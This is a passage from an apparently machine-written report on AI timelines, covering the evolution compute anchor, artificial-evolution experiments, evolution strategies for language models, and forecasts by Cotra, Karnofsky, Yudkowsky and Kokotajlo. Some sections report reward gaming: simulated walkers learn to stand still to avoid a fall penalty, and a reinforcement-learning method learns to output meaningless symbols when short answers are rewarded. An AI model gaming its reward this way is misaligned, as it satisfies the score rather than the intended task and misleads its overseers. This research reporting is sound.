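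These figures do not follow from the method as described. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules in a billion years. By Landauer's principle, that energy could erase at most about 10<sup>54</sup> bits. Even if each FLOP took ten thousand erasures, the limit would be 10<sup>50</sup> FLOP, compared with the published 10<sup>45</sup>. A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts would turn the same sunlight into about 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, compared with the published 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>. Getting the published figures would require leaving out nearly all the sunlight, so they are not good reasons to lower the anchor.

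Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that critics often confuse how much computation evolution did with how much people would need for an evolution-like search with modern technology. The counts of atoms and sunlight concern evolution in nature. For anyone planning a simulation, the most serious correction is the computation needed to simulate the environment. The allowance for luck, up to six orders of magnitude, also matters, because people might have to run the simulation more than once.

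### Comparison with current training runs

AI companies usually don't disclose how much computation they use to train their models. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the initial learning from text. The largest Claude models may have used more, and one commenter on the Shortform guesses about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

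The evolution anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is a million billion times as large as a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Running at full speed, it would need about two trillion years to do 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI's growth rates make the gap look much smaller:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Years to grow by 15 orders of magnitude |
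|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5 times | 21 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 38 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 87 |

The first row comes from dividing 15 orders of magnitude by 0.7, the number that training computation gains each year. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for this rate, four- to sixfold growth a year, gives 19 to 25 years. Starting from Grok 4 instead of 10<sup>26</sup> shortens the estimate by only one year.

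The rows differ because training runs have grown faster than the technology behind them. Epoch AI found that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending. Spending cannot rise this fast for long. The cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and if a run costs $100 million now, 21 years at that rate would raise the cost to about $2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, roughly 220,000 times what the world produces in a year.

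Electricity sets another limit. The largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt. At today's efficiency, doing 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in a year would take two trillion such data centres. Together they would use about 12,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips will become more efficient, but they would have to improve enormously before such a run was physically possible.

Some of the past growth also came from one-time changes. Companies have been training their models for longer, which accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because starting later would allow better chips and methods, and that leading systems will reach this limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth would fall from 5 times to about 3.6 times a year, and the 21 years would become 27, unless companies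 added chips faster to compensate. Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power already had nearly half of the total, so an average one of them could increase its computing power only about tenfold by taking all the rest.

Cotra also capped the trends, assuming that the price of computation would fall at most a million-fold from its 2020 level and that spending on one run would not exceed 1% of the largest country's yearly output. For the United States, that is now about $300 billion, or 3,000 times the cost of a $100 million run. Even if the full fall in price were still to come, lower prices and higher spending would provide only about 9.5 of the 15 orders of magnitude. More efficient methods would have to supply the other 5.5, slightly more than the five that Cotra allowed.

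The starting figure is as uncertain as the growth rates. At a growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, needing ten orders of magnitude less computation would bring the date forward by about 14 years, and an environment that added seven orders of magnitude would delay it by ten years. Better algorithms can also make much of the extra computation unnecessary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in AI to algorithms as well as to more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also says that progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

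## Experiments in simulated evolution

The computation estimates for simulated evolution assume that a search keeps making progress for as long as it runs. People have evolved programs on computers for decades, though on a much smaller scale, and those experiments can test this assumption. Most runs progressed quickly at first and then stopped producing anything new.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copy themselves. Thomas Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. The programs competed for processor time and for space in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. When the memory was about 80% full, the software began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. Copying was slightly unreliable, so offspring sometimes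 differed from their parents.

Ray set no fitness function, so any program that left more copies became more common, however it did so. He argued that selection by criteria fixed in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the creatures cannot invent their own ways to succeed.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Each program measured its own length by searching for a marker at its end. A single flipped bit could turn a marker in the middle into a copy of the end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. The short offspring had lost the copying routine, but Tierra let programs execute each other's code, so it used a neighbour's. An arms race followed:

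| Type of program | Length | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and the first parasites could not exploit it |
| New parasite | 51 | Got around the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over the processors of parasites that used its routine |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Could copy itself only next to similar programs |
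| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and intercepted the control they passed to each other |

Ray designed none of these strategies, but they were all ways of getting copied, which was the only thing Tierra selected for. His longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then were replaced within another one or two million by programs about 400 to 800 instructions long. Ray did not see these communities shift to a very different program size again. Two of them died out, probably because longer programs accumulated more copying errors than they could survive.

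### How rewards shaped the outcome in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added bonus processor time for programs that perform computational tasks, and researchers can choose which tasks earn it. Researchers can therefore change the fitness function without changing anything else.

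Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, did this with nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. They had to build everything else by combining nands, and the reward doubled with each extra nand that a function needed:

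| Functions | Fewest nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, so a program that performed all nine functions received 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much energy for its length as one that performed none. Simpler functions in the table can also be used to build harder ones. For example, XOR outputs a 1 wherever two strings differ, so a program that can do XOR needs only one more nand, to reverse the answer, to do EQU.

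Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform no logic. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. The shortest EQU program that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and with 26 possible instructions at each position, there are about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> sequences of that length. Many different programs perform EQU, so a blind search would not have to find one particular sequence, but 20 million attempts would still cover only a tiny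 fraction of the possibilities. The smaller rewards therefore saved an enormous amount of computation.

EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, so no particular step was essential. The steps also didn't all have to be improvements. In the population that the researchers traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU stopped working when they reversed it. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a search that discarded every setback would have missed this path.

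Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer for biology, where the question is whether complex features can evolve at all. Evolving general AI is harder. The experimenters knew what they wanted and could rank the simpler functions by difficulty, but nobody has such a list for general intelligence. A list with gaps would be enough, but even a complete one would stop rewarding new abilities once a program had them all. In this experiment, a program that could perform all nine functions could improve further only by copying itself more efficiently.

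### Clune's three pillars

Clune's AI-generating algorithm is meant to avoid the need for such a list. Each of its three parts, which he calls pillars, uses a search to produce something that people usually design.

The first pillar is the structure of the neural network. By 2019, automated searches had found networks that beat the best human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

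The second pillar is the learning algorithm. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete learning programs from basic mathematical operations, without giving the search any ready-made parts of neural networks. The search found small neural networks, then improved on them in tests with versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The best programs included known techniques such as averaging a network's weights over time. When training data was scarce, the search arrived at something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it does not just memorise the examples.

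These results show that evolution can find sound learning methods with little expert help. However, it mostly rediscovered methods that people already had, and the tasks were small. The 2025 learning rule of Oh and colleagues beat human designs, but the search that found it used gradients.

Clune's third pillar is the learning environment. He explains that earlier work stalled because the competing programs evolved while the rest of their environment stayed fixed. Researchers had hoped that this competition would drive endless progress, and it did produce excellent players of Go and the video game *Dota*. But a program that plays Go against itself will not learn to drive or write poetry, however long it plays.

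He also rejects rewarding intelligence directly. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine starting with bacteria and selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test could not guide the search until something about as clever as a child existed. Selecting for a score can also lead the search away from the goal. Microwave ovens came from work on radar, and an inventor who kept only devices that heated food slightly faster would probably never have developed radar.

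Clune therefore wants an algorithm that keeps creating new challenges and programs that can meet them, in the hope that one of these programs will eventually be a general AI. He admits that he does not know what should count as a good challenge. Someone would still have to write a fitness function, but for the environments instead of the creatures.

### Environments that evolve

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an early version of the third pillar, with Clune as one of the senior authors. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot that walks in two dimensions. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network with only about 2,800 adjustable numbers. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

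1. It randomly alters courses whose walkers are doing well. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and gives priority to unusual ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course by testing many slightly different copies of the network and moving towards the better ones.
3. It regularly tries each walker on the other courses, and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

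A walker had to reach the end with a score of at least 230 to solve a course. Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, five times per course. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The scoring was misleading in the way Clune had in mind. Walkers lost 100 points for falling over and none for standing still, so they learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle.

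The researchers also tried raising the difficulty gradually towards each target course, with the same amount of training as POET. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the harder ones. When they stopped POET from transferring walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

In one exchange, a walker on flat ground had learned to move on its knees. Its offspring, on a course with small tree stumps, had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the offspring back to flat ground, further training raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. Someone trying to improve walking on flat ground would have had no obvious reason to add stumps.

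But POET could vary only the roughness of the ground and the size or number of stumps, gaps and stairs, up to fixed limits, so it could widen a gap but not add a door or a river. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original test was too limited and that there was no general measure of open-ended progress to judge it by. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) extended the approach by evolving the robots' bodies too. Clune next had neural networks generate the training material, since a network can in principle produce any kind of data. In an early test, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast from generated images as from real ones, although the generated images were unrecognisable to people. However, people had chosen the target task.

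### Evolution strategies for language models

Large language models have given evolutionary methods a new use. An evolution strategy, the method POET used to train its walkers, estimates how to improve a network without calculating a gradient. It makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on a task. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in the others.

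For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and a computer tests four altered copies:

| Change to *a* | Change to *b* | Score | Score minus the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 8 | +3 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 |

Multiplying each change to *a* by the last column and averaging gives (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. The same calculation for *b* gives (1 − 3 − 3 + 1)/4 = −1. The strategy therefore raises *a* and lowers *b* by half as much. In general,

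new weights = old weights + step size × average of (relative score × noise).

The method uses only the scores, so it works even when a task has no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on comparing a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows, which makes ordinary gradient training difficult.

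Researchers long assumed this could not work for models with billions of weights, because random noise would almost never point in a useful direction. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that 30 copies per round were enough to fine-tune such models (train them further for a particular task). Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. They tested the method on Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that sample a model's answers and use gradients to make the better ones more likely.

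| Model and number of weights | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best with reinforcement learning | With an evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods had the same number of practice evaluations. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth of its evaluations to match reinforcement learning. It also used less memory because it skips backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, the reinforcement learning method GRPO sometimes learned to output meaningless symbols, but the evolution strategy did not.

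The large lead may be specific to Countdown and the settings used. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO again and found similar accuracy, although the two methods changed the models in different ways.

Training a model from scratch takes much more computation. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) first had to reduce the computation that large populations require. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and altering them normally takes a million random numbers per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies two lists of 1,000 random numbers to produce the million changes, so each copy needs only 2,000. For models with a billion weights, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

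The researchers then trained a small language model from scratch, using only 8-bit integers and up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. It scored 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text, where lower is better, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with a simple form of gradient descent. This shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from scratch, but the two models had different designs and both were tiny by current standards.

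The method also needed far more computation for each update. The million copies shared 16 pieces of text. Calculating a gradient takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, so an ordinary update on 16 pieces of text takes about as much as 48 runs. If each copy processes one piece, the largest population needs more than 20,000 times as much arithmetic for one update. Integer arithmetic uses fewer resources, and the copies can run in parallel, but these advantages are far too small to offset the difference.

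Fine-tuning may need so few copies because a trained model already has most of the necessary abilities, so many small changes to its weights are useful. Qiu and colleagues suggest something similar, though nobody has confirmed it. If so, evolution strategies work best after gradient descent has given a model most of the abilities it needs.

Evolution strategies are also a very limited form of evolution. After each round, the copies merge back into one model, so there are no separate lineages and no new designs. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of problems, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows, provided the noise is small enough. The success of evolution strategies is therefore better evidence about how to adjust a network than about whether a search could invent one.

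### Why most runs stop producing novelty

Open-endedness is the ability of a system to keep producing new and increasingly complex things. Life on Earth is the standard example. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), one reason is that most definitions require people to specify in advance what kinds of novelty to look for, but an open-ended system should produce kinds that nobody expected.

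*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a proposal by Banzhaf and colleagues that separates novelty into levels. Variation produces new examples of things that the current description of a system already covers. Innovation requires changing the description, and transformation requires changing the concepts used to write descriptions. Only a system that keeps producing innovation and transformation counts as open-ended. In POET, a higher stump is variation. A river would be an innovation, but POET can't produce one because its list of obstacles is fixed.

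*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual outcome of artificial evolution as a burst of adaptation followed by stagnation. The population settles on a solution that is better than any similar one, and new variants stop spreading. Researchers have three main explanations for this.

**Poor environments.** Clune thinks creatures stop improving once they have met every challenge their world contains. Avida's nine rewards and POET's short list of obstacles fit this view. Other evolving creatures can supply some of the missing challenges. A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, found that evolving alongside other organisms led to more complex traits. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a "food chain" of programs that live on each other's outputs, so that every new type changes the environment for the rest.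 But Tierra's parasites and hosts also challenged each other, and its communities still spent most of their time in stasis.

**The experiments used too little computation.** Ray's longest run would have taken about two days at the speed of the larger computers he used. Even if each of its instructions took a thousand operations on the real machine, a modern AI chip could do it in about three thousandths of a second. A POET run took ten days on 256 processor cores. At ten billion operations per second per core, that is about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the evolution anchor is more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as large. The experiments have therefore tested only a minute fraction of what natural evolution did.

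Extra computation helps only if the system can still produce something new. Running POET for longer would not add an obstacle it cannot generate, such as a river, and testing nearly twice as many variants did not produce EQU when simpler functions earned no reward. However, someone who stopped a Tierra run after a billion instructions could have concluded that it had stalled permanently, when it was about to change abruptly. It is hard to tell whether a system has stopped changing permanently without running it for much longer.

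**A flawed notion of fitness.** Ray blamed criteria chosen in advance, and POET's motionless walkers show how a reasonable score can leave a search stuck. Lehman and Stanley's "novelty search" ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves most differently from earlier candidates. It solved some mazes that a search for the exit could not. Clune doubts that novelty is enough, because natural evolution also rewards doing well within each way of life. He prefers methods that keep the best performer of each type, as POET does with its courses.

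Removing the fitness function does not solve the problem either. Tierra had none, and selection did not favor intelligence in its programs because the easiest way to leave more copies was often to become shorter. All three explanations probably apply to some extent. A richer environment takes more computation to simulate, and people can leave out the fitness function only if the environment selects for the abilities they want.

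Recent projects are still working on these problems. *Genesis* (2026) is a platform for studying evolution without fitness functions. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) looks for the simplest models in which complexity keeps growing. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) searches among simulated worlds in which small neural networks control how cells on a grid change. *TerraLingua* puts agents based on language models into a shared world and gives them no set objectives, though the agents start with a great deal of human knowledge.

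### Simulated evolution as a route on its own

Searches that started without human knowledge have produced parasites, a program that compares binary strings, robots that cross rough ground and small image classifiers. This supports one part of the evolutionary argument, that blind variation and selection can build complicated designs nobody planned, including ones that depend on dozens of parts working together. None of these searches has come close to language or general reasoning. The larger successes, such as AlphaEvolve and the fine-tuning of language models, relied on models that had already learned from human writing.

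The failures are weaker evidence against this route than they may seem, because the runs were so small. Neural networks also looked unpromising for decades before computers were fast enough to train large ones. But researchers who enlarged neural networks saw test scores rise steadily as they added computation, which gave them a reason to continue. Researchers who simulate evolution have no agreed measure of open-ended progress, so they cannot plot progress against computation or estimate what a run a million times larger would achieve.

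## What several routes together imply for timing

A route that will probably fail can still bring a forecast forward, because general AI arrives by whichever route succeeds first. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> be the chances that direct engineering, a tool-designed agent and simulated evolution would each produce general AI by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

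*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>).

Suppose the chances of success are 30% for the direct route, 20% for the tool route and 5% for simulated evolution. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 53%, so the total chance of success is about 47%. Most of the increase over 30% comes from the tool route, since the total would still be 44% without simulated evolution.

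The median date for general AI is earlier with several routes together than with any one of them alone. If two independent routes each had an even chance of succeeding by 2040, there would be a 75% chance that at least one succeeded by then.

### Routes that succeed or fail together

The three routes are not really independent, and the total depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the routes | Total chance |
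|---|---|
| At most one of them could succeed by the date | 55% |
| They are independent | 47% |
| They share an unknown level of difficulty (example below) | 43% |
| The smaller chances fall wholly within the largest | 30% |

In the last row, direct engineering succeeds by the date in every case where one of the other routes would, so the other routes add nothing.

The third row assumes an even chance that general AI is easy or hard to build. If it is easy, the three routes have chances of 50%, 35% and 9%. If it is hard, they have chances of 10%, 5% and 1%. The averages are still 30%, 20% and 5%, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 70% in the easy case and 15% in the hard case, which averages 43%.

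All three routes need a great deal of computing power, so a shortage of chips or a ban on large computations would delay them all. The most successful work on the indirect routes also relies on language models that direct engineering produced, so it would slow if those models stopped improving. But the routes compete for resources, since chips that run an evolutionary search cannot train a language model at the same time.

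Forecasters can also count the tool route twice. Anyone who extrapolates recent progress at AI companies has already included some of the tool route, because AI systems did part of the research behind that progress. Adding a separate 20% for the tool route would make the total too high.

### Bounds and central estimates

A route can be useful to a forecaster even if nobody expects people to take it. Suppose one route is certain to work and people will be able to afford it by 2080. Unless something stops them from using it, 2080 is an upper bound on when general AI will arrive, and a cheaper route could only bring the date forward. A central estimate, the date that general AI is as likely to arrive before as after, depends on every route, including those nobody has thought of yet.

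No route is certain to work, so the bound is only probabilistic. If a route had a 70% chance of working and, independently, an 80% chance of being affordable by 2080, the probability of general AI by then would be at least 56%, assuming somebody used the route.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI has features of both. It gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, spreading probability over a range of amounts because the answer was uncertain. She then projected how much computation a project could afford each year as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. The forecast for a given year is the probability that a project could afford the computation required.

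The calculation follows one path, a very large training run. Cotra argued that by the time people could afford that path, somebody might plausibly have used "that route or any cheaper route". This upper-bound reasoning suggests that her dates are too late. But she also expected obstacles that her model left out, such as a lack of suitable training data, which would make the dates too early. She treated the result as a rough central estimate.

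Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of her work. He thought people would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error that the model describes. He also thought that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. The model still helped him judge which probabilities were reasonable:

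| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Computing power, according to Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some plausible scenarios |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | Enough to match the computation of all animals in history |

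Simulated evolution matters most in the last row. Karnofsky did not expect people to rerun evolution, but he was more confident that some method would work by 2100 because they might be able to afford a rerun. This support is weaker than it looks, because the computation in the evolution anchor is only just affordable under Cotra's own limits on prices, spending and algorithms, and a rerun might need much more than the anchor allows.

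### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, calls forecasts of this kind "the trick that never works". His first example is Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain's 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that general AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but general AI did not arrive.

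Yudkowsky explains the failure by splitting the problem into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He compares predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

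He was especially dismissive of estimates based on the computation done by evolution. He thought that route appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and that people were bound to learn something that made a less computationally demanding route possible. He compared AI developers to shoppers, who "buy where goods are cheapest and delivered earliest". In 1960, he suggested, an evolutionary search might have been the least computationally demanding way to get general AI from an unlimited computer. Gradient descent has since cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected later discoveries to cut it further.

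This supports treating the evolution anchor as an upper bound, but Yudkowsky did not accept even a soft bound from Cotra's large training run. He suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving soon after GPT-3's level, however large they became. If a method cannot work at all, we learn nothing from the date when people can afford it. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. In his dialogue, an imaginary opponent points out that these two criticisms conflict, and Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He then separates them by saying that we can learn very little from the method and that he has other reasons to expect general AI sooner.

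The main disagreement in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is over whether the large training run would work. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. He also defended Moravec's prediction of 2010 to 2020. He considered it impressively close for a forecast made decades ahead about a technology with no known design, compared with the common view that general AI was nowhere in sight.

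### A trillion times more computing power

Earlier in 2021, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo had instead fixed the amount of computation and asked what people could build with it. In his thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). Researchers then have five years to use them with the ideas they had at the time. The largest projects could use 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, compared with about 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3.

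He describes five projects:

| Project | What people would do |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a network the size of a human brain on about 30,000 video games, the internet's text and other material |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a huge language model, link many copies into organisations, and evolve the organisations for 50,000 generations |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve creatures in a virtual world the size of a planet |
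| Skunkworks | Use evolutionary search and detailed simulations to design technology such as rocket engines |
| Neuromorph | Simulate brains based on scans, and search for versions that learn |

Crystal Nights is the project closest to simulated evolution. Even its imaginary budget is a million times smaller than the evolution anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Kokotajlo suggests making up the difference by starting with large-brained land animals, letting big brains run on few resources, and letting parents pass on some of what they learn. The simulated world could also contain monoliths that give food to creatures that solve puzzles. These measures might save enough computation, but nobody has tested them at a scale where general intelligence could appear.

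Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one of these or similar projects would produce transformative AI at 90%. He read Cotra's estimate as implying about 50%, and calculated that raising it even to 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier, around 2040.

His confidence comes partly from having five projects. If they were independent, a 37% chance of success for each would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But they could all fail for the same reason. Kokotajlo's own example is a special mental structure that people could find only through a blind search too large even for Crystal Nights. Reaching 90% therefore requires either more confidence in the individual projects or a good reason to think such a shared obstacle is unlikely.

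A commenter on the essay noted that people estimating how much computation an AI design needs often assume the design is a sensible way to use it. Anyone with enough computation to rerun evolution would also have enough for the other projects, most of which would need far less. Simulated evolution is therefore more useful for estimating the latest date general AI might arrive than for predicting the most likely date.

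### How Cotra's forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was right about the importance of computing power and fairly close on its price and on companies' spending. But her median date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200%, so each year the same result took a third as much computation as the year before.

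Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because it might require advances on several separate problems. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

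Once Cotra's smaller errors are included, the computation available to a project, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. GPT-3's training computation was about twelve orders of magnitude below 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, the rough middle of her range. Starting from 2020, closing that gap would take about 22 years at the expected rate (2042) and 12 years at the actual rate (2032). Her own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending growth and price declines to reach limits.

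Alexander also reports a 2025 reassessment by John Crox, who put updated growth rates into a later model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought. The resulting forecast was general AI in 2030. Many current forecasts give a similar date, but general AI has not arrived, so this agreement does not yet confirm the method. Karnofsky's claims about 2060 and 2100 also remain untested.

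The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Language models kept improving well past the level where Yudkowsky suspected they would stop, although developers also changed how they trained and used them. No new method has replaced neural networks. But Yudkowsky was right that developers would find methods that need less compute faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander describes Yudkowsky as reasoning that general AI would arrive early if either the existing approach worked quickly or people found a better one. The existing approach has turned out to be faster.

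Cotra's range of anchors mattered much less than this error. Alexander found that the result barely changed when he kept only the anchor he considered most plausible, which was based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. The highest and lowest anchors had roughly cancelled out, so the evolution anchor had little influence on the median.

### How a feedback loop changes the forecast

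Cotra's model assumed that algorithms improve at a fairly steady rate. The tool route could change that rate through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further. According to Alexander, when Davidson added self-improvement to Cotra's model in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. As a simple example, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling their capability doubles the speed of research. Improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling of capability takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the last. Since the systems now work twice as fast, the time changes by a factor of

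2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2.

If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice the effort at twice the speed, so the time stays the same. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before:

| *r* | Effort compared with the last doubling | Time compared with the last doubling | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 31 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
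| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 2.8 years |

With an *r* of 2, the calculation produces infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years, which is impossible because software has limits. The value of *r* should also fall as the best improvements run out. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore also consider how far software is from its limits and how much the first fully automated research systems would speed up progress.

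This changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. If progress is steady, a forecaster can divide the estimated remaining distance to general AI by the yearly rate. But with a strong feedback loop, the last part of that distance may take months, so the date depends mostly on when AI can take over AI research, and more of the probability falls soon after that point. A forecast can still have a long late tail, because AI may not take over the research soon, or *r* may be below 1.

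The example also assumes full automation. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, by the same law that Gwern applied to human review.

### Can better software make up for scarce chips?

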